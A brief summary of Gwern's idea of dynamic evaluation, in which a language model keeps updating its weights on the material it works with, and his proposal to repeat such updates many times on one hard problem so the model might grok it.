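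Dynamic evaluation falls between prompting and full training. The model keeps updating its weights on the material it is working with. Gwern says this can make a small model perform as well as a much larger one, or as one with far more relevant text in its prompt. He proposes repeating these updates, perhaps thousands of times, on a single hard problem in the hope that the model will grok it. He knows of no earlier attempt to do this, and the model's answers might not change for many updates, so it would be hard to tell whether the method was working.
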